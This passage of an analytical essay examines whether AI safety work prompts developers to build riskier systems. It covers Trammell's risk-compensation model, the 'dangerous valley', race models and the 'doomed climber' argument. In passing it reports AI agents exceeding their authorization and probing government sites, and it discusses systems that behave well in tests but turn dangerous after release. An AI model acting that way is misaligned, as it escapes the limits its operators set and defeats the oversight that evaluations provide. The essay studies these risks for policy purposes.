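Trammell's model predicts compensation only if developers are holding back for the sake of safety. Commenters on his post questioned whether developers were doing so. If companies already build the most capable systems they can, they cannot respond to safety work by building more capable ones, so the offset in the model is zero. One commenter saw little restraint in the industry at the time and thought there might never be any. Trammell agreed that there was not much yet, but expected more once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

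The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that a technology that is hard to make safe will not necessarily cause many accidents, because people may use it only where it is safe enough. If engineers couldn't build reliable planes, people wouldn't fly. If household robots kept killing cats, companies would have trouble selling them. Carlsmith is more worried about AI systems that behave well enough in tests to be useful but become dangerous after release. People limit their use based on how safe a system seems, so their caution will not protect them from one that only appears safe.

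By autumn 2026 at least one leading developer was holding back some of its more capable systems. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model in September but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that this version had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

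OpenAI also paused training of its latest models after safety incidents involving its AI agents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Training then depends on something like a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

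Under a rule like this, more safety work allows more capability. Better safeguards let OpenAI resume training, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the company said it planned to widen access to the model and loosen its cyber restrictions over time. In Trammell's model, a developer that accepts at most a 10% risk of catastrophe can deploy about 0.105 units of capability for each unit of safety work. If safety work doubles, the developer deploys twice as much capability and the risk stays at 10%, an offset of 100%. The rule works like the error budgets that technology companies set for their online services.

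But a full offset is no reason to drop the rule. At S = 10, this developer runs a 10% risk, compared with 59% for the developer without a limit in the first table. Even the developer that has reached its limit on capability, and no longer offsets anything, runs a 26% risk. The offset measures how much of the next safety gain a developer will use up, not how much danger it accepts.

The events of 2026 support Trammell's prediction that restraint would grow, but they don't show how strongly developers compensate. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for restraint, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Nobody knows what it would have released with better or worse safeguards.

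The commenters also pointed out that much safety research doesn't make systems safer directly. Evaluations, for example, measure how dangerous a system is. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra led OpenAI to deploy less, which is the opposite of compensation. When many companies could build a dangerous system, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one least worried about the risk, so a shared understanding of that risk can also help. But a good test result can encourage a release, so evaluations reduce risk only if they are accurate and developers act on bad results.

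### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer takes the full loss from a catastrophe into account because it would die too. In a smaller disaster, a company may bear only part of the loss. Guest and colleagues argue that, as a result, improving alignment can sometimes make society less safe, which they call the "dangerous valley" problem. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended.

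If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will not release it. If it is very well aligned, the developer will release it and society will usually benefit. In between, the risk is worth taking for the developer but not for everyone else. For example, a release might bring the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $20 billion, while a disaster would cost the developer $20 billion and society $200 billion.

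| Chance of a disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | -$2 billion | -$100 billion | No |
| 30% | $4 billion | -$40 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $9 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

In the valley, where the chance of disaster is between 50% and 10%, the developer releases a system that leaves society worse off. Research that reduces the chance from 60% to 30% costs society $40 billion, because the developer would otherwise have released nothing. Research that reduces it to 5% leaves society $10 billion better off. Safety research therefore does harm if it stops partway, and its funders may not know how far along it is. Developers can also enter the valley without realizing it if they underestimate the risk.

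The valley also appears in Trammell's model if other people value life without AI more than the developer does. Suppose k is 5 for them and 1 for the developer, and capability cannot exceed 3. Their expected payoff falls from 5 to 3.6 as S rises from 1 to 2. It is still only 3.8 at S = 4, but reaches 5.9 at S = 10.

Guest and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap between the developer's interests and society's. A regulator could license risky systems and refuse any whose risk is too high for the public. Developers could also agree in advance to share very large profits. In the example, a developer that kept just $2 billion of its gain would release the system only if the chance of disaster was below 10%, the same threshold below which release benefits society. Guest and colleagues also recommend better protection against theft of AI models, because a single reckless group could release a stolen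 model whatever everyone else decided.

They think alignment work is extremely valuable and do not conclude that people should stop it. They expect that the right policies can keep the problem under control. The valley is a reason to combine safety research with limits on release, especially where a modest improvement would be just enough to make a dangerous product profitable.

### Rival developers

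Competition gives developers another reason to respond to safety improvements by making systems more capable. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies choose between safety and performance. The announcement opens with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to make most AI systems safer and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

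After a safety improvement, each company could keep its old performance and be safer, but a company that accepts more risk can build a better system and beat its rivals. If they all do this, competition can wipe out the whole safety gain, unless they are already building systems so powerful that further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they have no caution left to give up. Small safety improvements are less dependable when companies are fairly careful.

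Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, while Trammell expects one in some circumstances. They differ mainly over how safety techniques work. In Trammell's formula, twice as much safety work allows twice as much capability at the same risk, however powerful the system already is. Modeling Cooperation points out that risk can rise overall only if a safety improvement works at every level of performance, which it considers a restrictive assumption. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon might do little to control a much more capable agent. Such a filter should cause less compensation, provided the developer knows its limits.

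Competition between AI companies can also increase danger without any prior improvement in safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is not risk compensation, because the companies are responding to their rivals rather than to an improvement in safety.

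With enough competitors, companies race to build AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part. Suppose the winner earns $10 billion if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company $100 billion. Even the winner expects to lose $12 billion ($8 billion in expected earnings minus $20 billion in expected damage). A company that stays out expects to lose $20 billion if another company wins. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects to lose $18.4 billion. So joining is better for the company unless its entry raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

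Researchers disagree about whether making computing power scarcer would make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of computing power affects what competing developers spend on safety. Their summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that a higher price is likely to improve safety if more capable systems need an increasingly large share of computing power for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can reduce the risk of a catastrophe when there are few companies, because each can put more into both safety and speed, but that they increase the risk when many companies compete.

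Information about rivals can also make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model countries developing a dangerous military technology. The countries compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a country that is behind will often catch up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable. They also warn that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety measures.

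Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit the basic idea. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But according to the University of Chicago article, a company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its rivals to slow down too. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Outside evaluators make it easier to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though neither company had promised a particular pace.

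These models show what could happen under their assumptions, but nobody has used data on AI companies to estimate the size of the effects. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also compete to be first without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and the market penalize companies that abandon it. If AI companies faced similar penalties, competition would be less likely to offset a safety gain.

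### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further, arguing in *AI Safety* that AI safety work may do more harm than good. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before falling and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

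Their argument about AI has the same structure and rests on four premises:

- AI will eventually suffer a serious safety failure, for instance one that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to go.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

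If AI becomes more powerful every year, a safety measure that only delays the first failure will make that failure worse, even if it doesn't change how developers behave. The argument therefore does not depend on risk compensation, though compensation would strengthen it by making AI more powerful sooner.

The argument depends largely on the premise that failure is certain. If a safety measure makes the first failure five times as harmful, and failure is certain with or without it, expected harm is five times as high. But if the measure also cuts the chance of ever having a failure to one in ten, expected harm is halved. As with the refunds, the measure breaks even when it makes failure one-fifth as likely.

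Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "Optimism" and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Safety systems depend on fallible people and equipment. Reliability becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. AI could help make itself safer, but if its powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched, a temporary imbalance could still be disastrous. These are reasons to think that failure is likely, but they don't show that it is certain. They are strongest if the possible harm has no upper limit.

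Another reply, "Mitigation", is to make failures less harmful, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same difficulties apply, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They accept that ordinary measures can be worthwhile, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell.

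The third reply that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, "holism", is to look beyond the first failure. They imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving only the village would make the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people would die overall. They present this as a challenge to their third premise, but it fits the second better. Saving the village does make the first disaster bigger, so the example instead undermines the assumption that a bigger first disaster means a worse outcome overall. They respond that a small early disaster might prevent later ones, and that making AI look safe could attract money and bring the final catastrophe sooner. They admit that such cases are complicated.

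Early failures can be instructive. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without using available methods to curb its strange behaviour, because the episode made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. That is a reason to let people see harmless failures. But a failure that killed 10,000 people would be a terrible way to learn, and the world might not respond by making later systems safer.

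The argument applies only to safety measures that help AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues say it doesn't cover sterilizing surgical instruments or locking a front door, because neither makes the eventual failure more dangerous. Trammell draws a similar distinction within AI safety. He prefers work that protects people from moderately capable systems that developers would deploy anyway, but doesn't make it much safer to deploy the powerful ones they had been holding back.
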